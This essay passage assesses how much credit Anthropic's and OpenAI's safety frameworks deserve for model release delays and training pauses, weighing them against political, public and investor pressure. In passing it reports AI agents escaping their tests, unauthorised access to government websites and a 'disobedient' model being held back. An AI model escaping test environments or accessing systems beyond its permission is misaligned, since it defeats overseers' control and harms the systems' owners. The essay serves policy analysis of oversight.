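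Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. As a trial, Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

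This decision is the easiest in the table to connect to a person. Amodei announced the delay, gave his reasons and assessed its competitive effect, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic starts training in January without improving its security, anyone can ask him why. The RSO's opinion of the plan is less clear.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement partly replaces the commitment Anthropic withdrew in February, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe. The policy specifies no test result that would oblige them to change their minds, and it would not stop a later chief executive from disagreeing with Amodei.

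### How much credit the frameworks deserve

A framework deserves the most credit when it requires a burdensome decision that the company had no other strong reason to make. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 come closest to this. No public incident had forced the company to act, and its written threshold led directly to new protections, although the company had just narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra also followed a written rule, but the company had many other reasons to be careful at the time.

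The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) linked the August pause to the recent breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even without a framework, a company whose agents had just escaped from their tests would have had good reason to secure its systems and prevent the theft of a model that could attack well-defended networks.

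Political pressure was strong by September. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives met President Trump and signed the White House Accord. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing the unauthorised access to government websites. *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI had held back the model, so it's uncertain how much the company would have explained without press coverage. The timing doesn't prove that Jain's reasons were false. Safety staff may have found it easier to win an argument that week because releasing a disobedient model then would have been so embarrassing.

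Anthropic faced different pressure in November. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe AI lab. Over the weekend before the essay, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes growing pressure on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt the company much.

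In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but writes that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The same could be true of OpenAI. A delay may look voluntary because the company has not disclosed a security weakness, a shortage of computing power or a warning from the government.

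The frameworks can still be useful despite these pressures. When OpenAI's evaluators found that Astra might be dangerous, they could point to a threshold the company had already published, and the chief executive would have had to explain any decision to ignore it. Outside pressure could then have made that decision harder to explain. The effects of the framework and of outside pressure are hard to separate using only a handful of cases, especially when companies choose which ones to announce.

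Better evidence would come from decisions that get no publicity. OpenAI could publish how often its leadership had rejected the SAG's advice, and whether the leadership had been more or less cautious than the SAG. Anthropic could report how often the chief executive and the RSO had initially disagreed about a release. These records would show whether the companies' rules had ever stopped a launch when there was no scandal, rival's disclosure or White House meeting.
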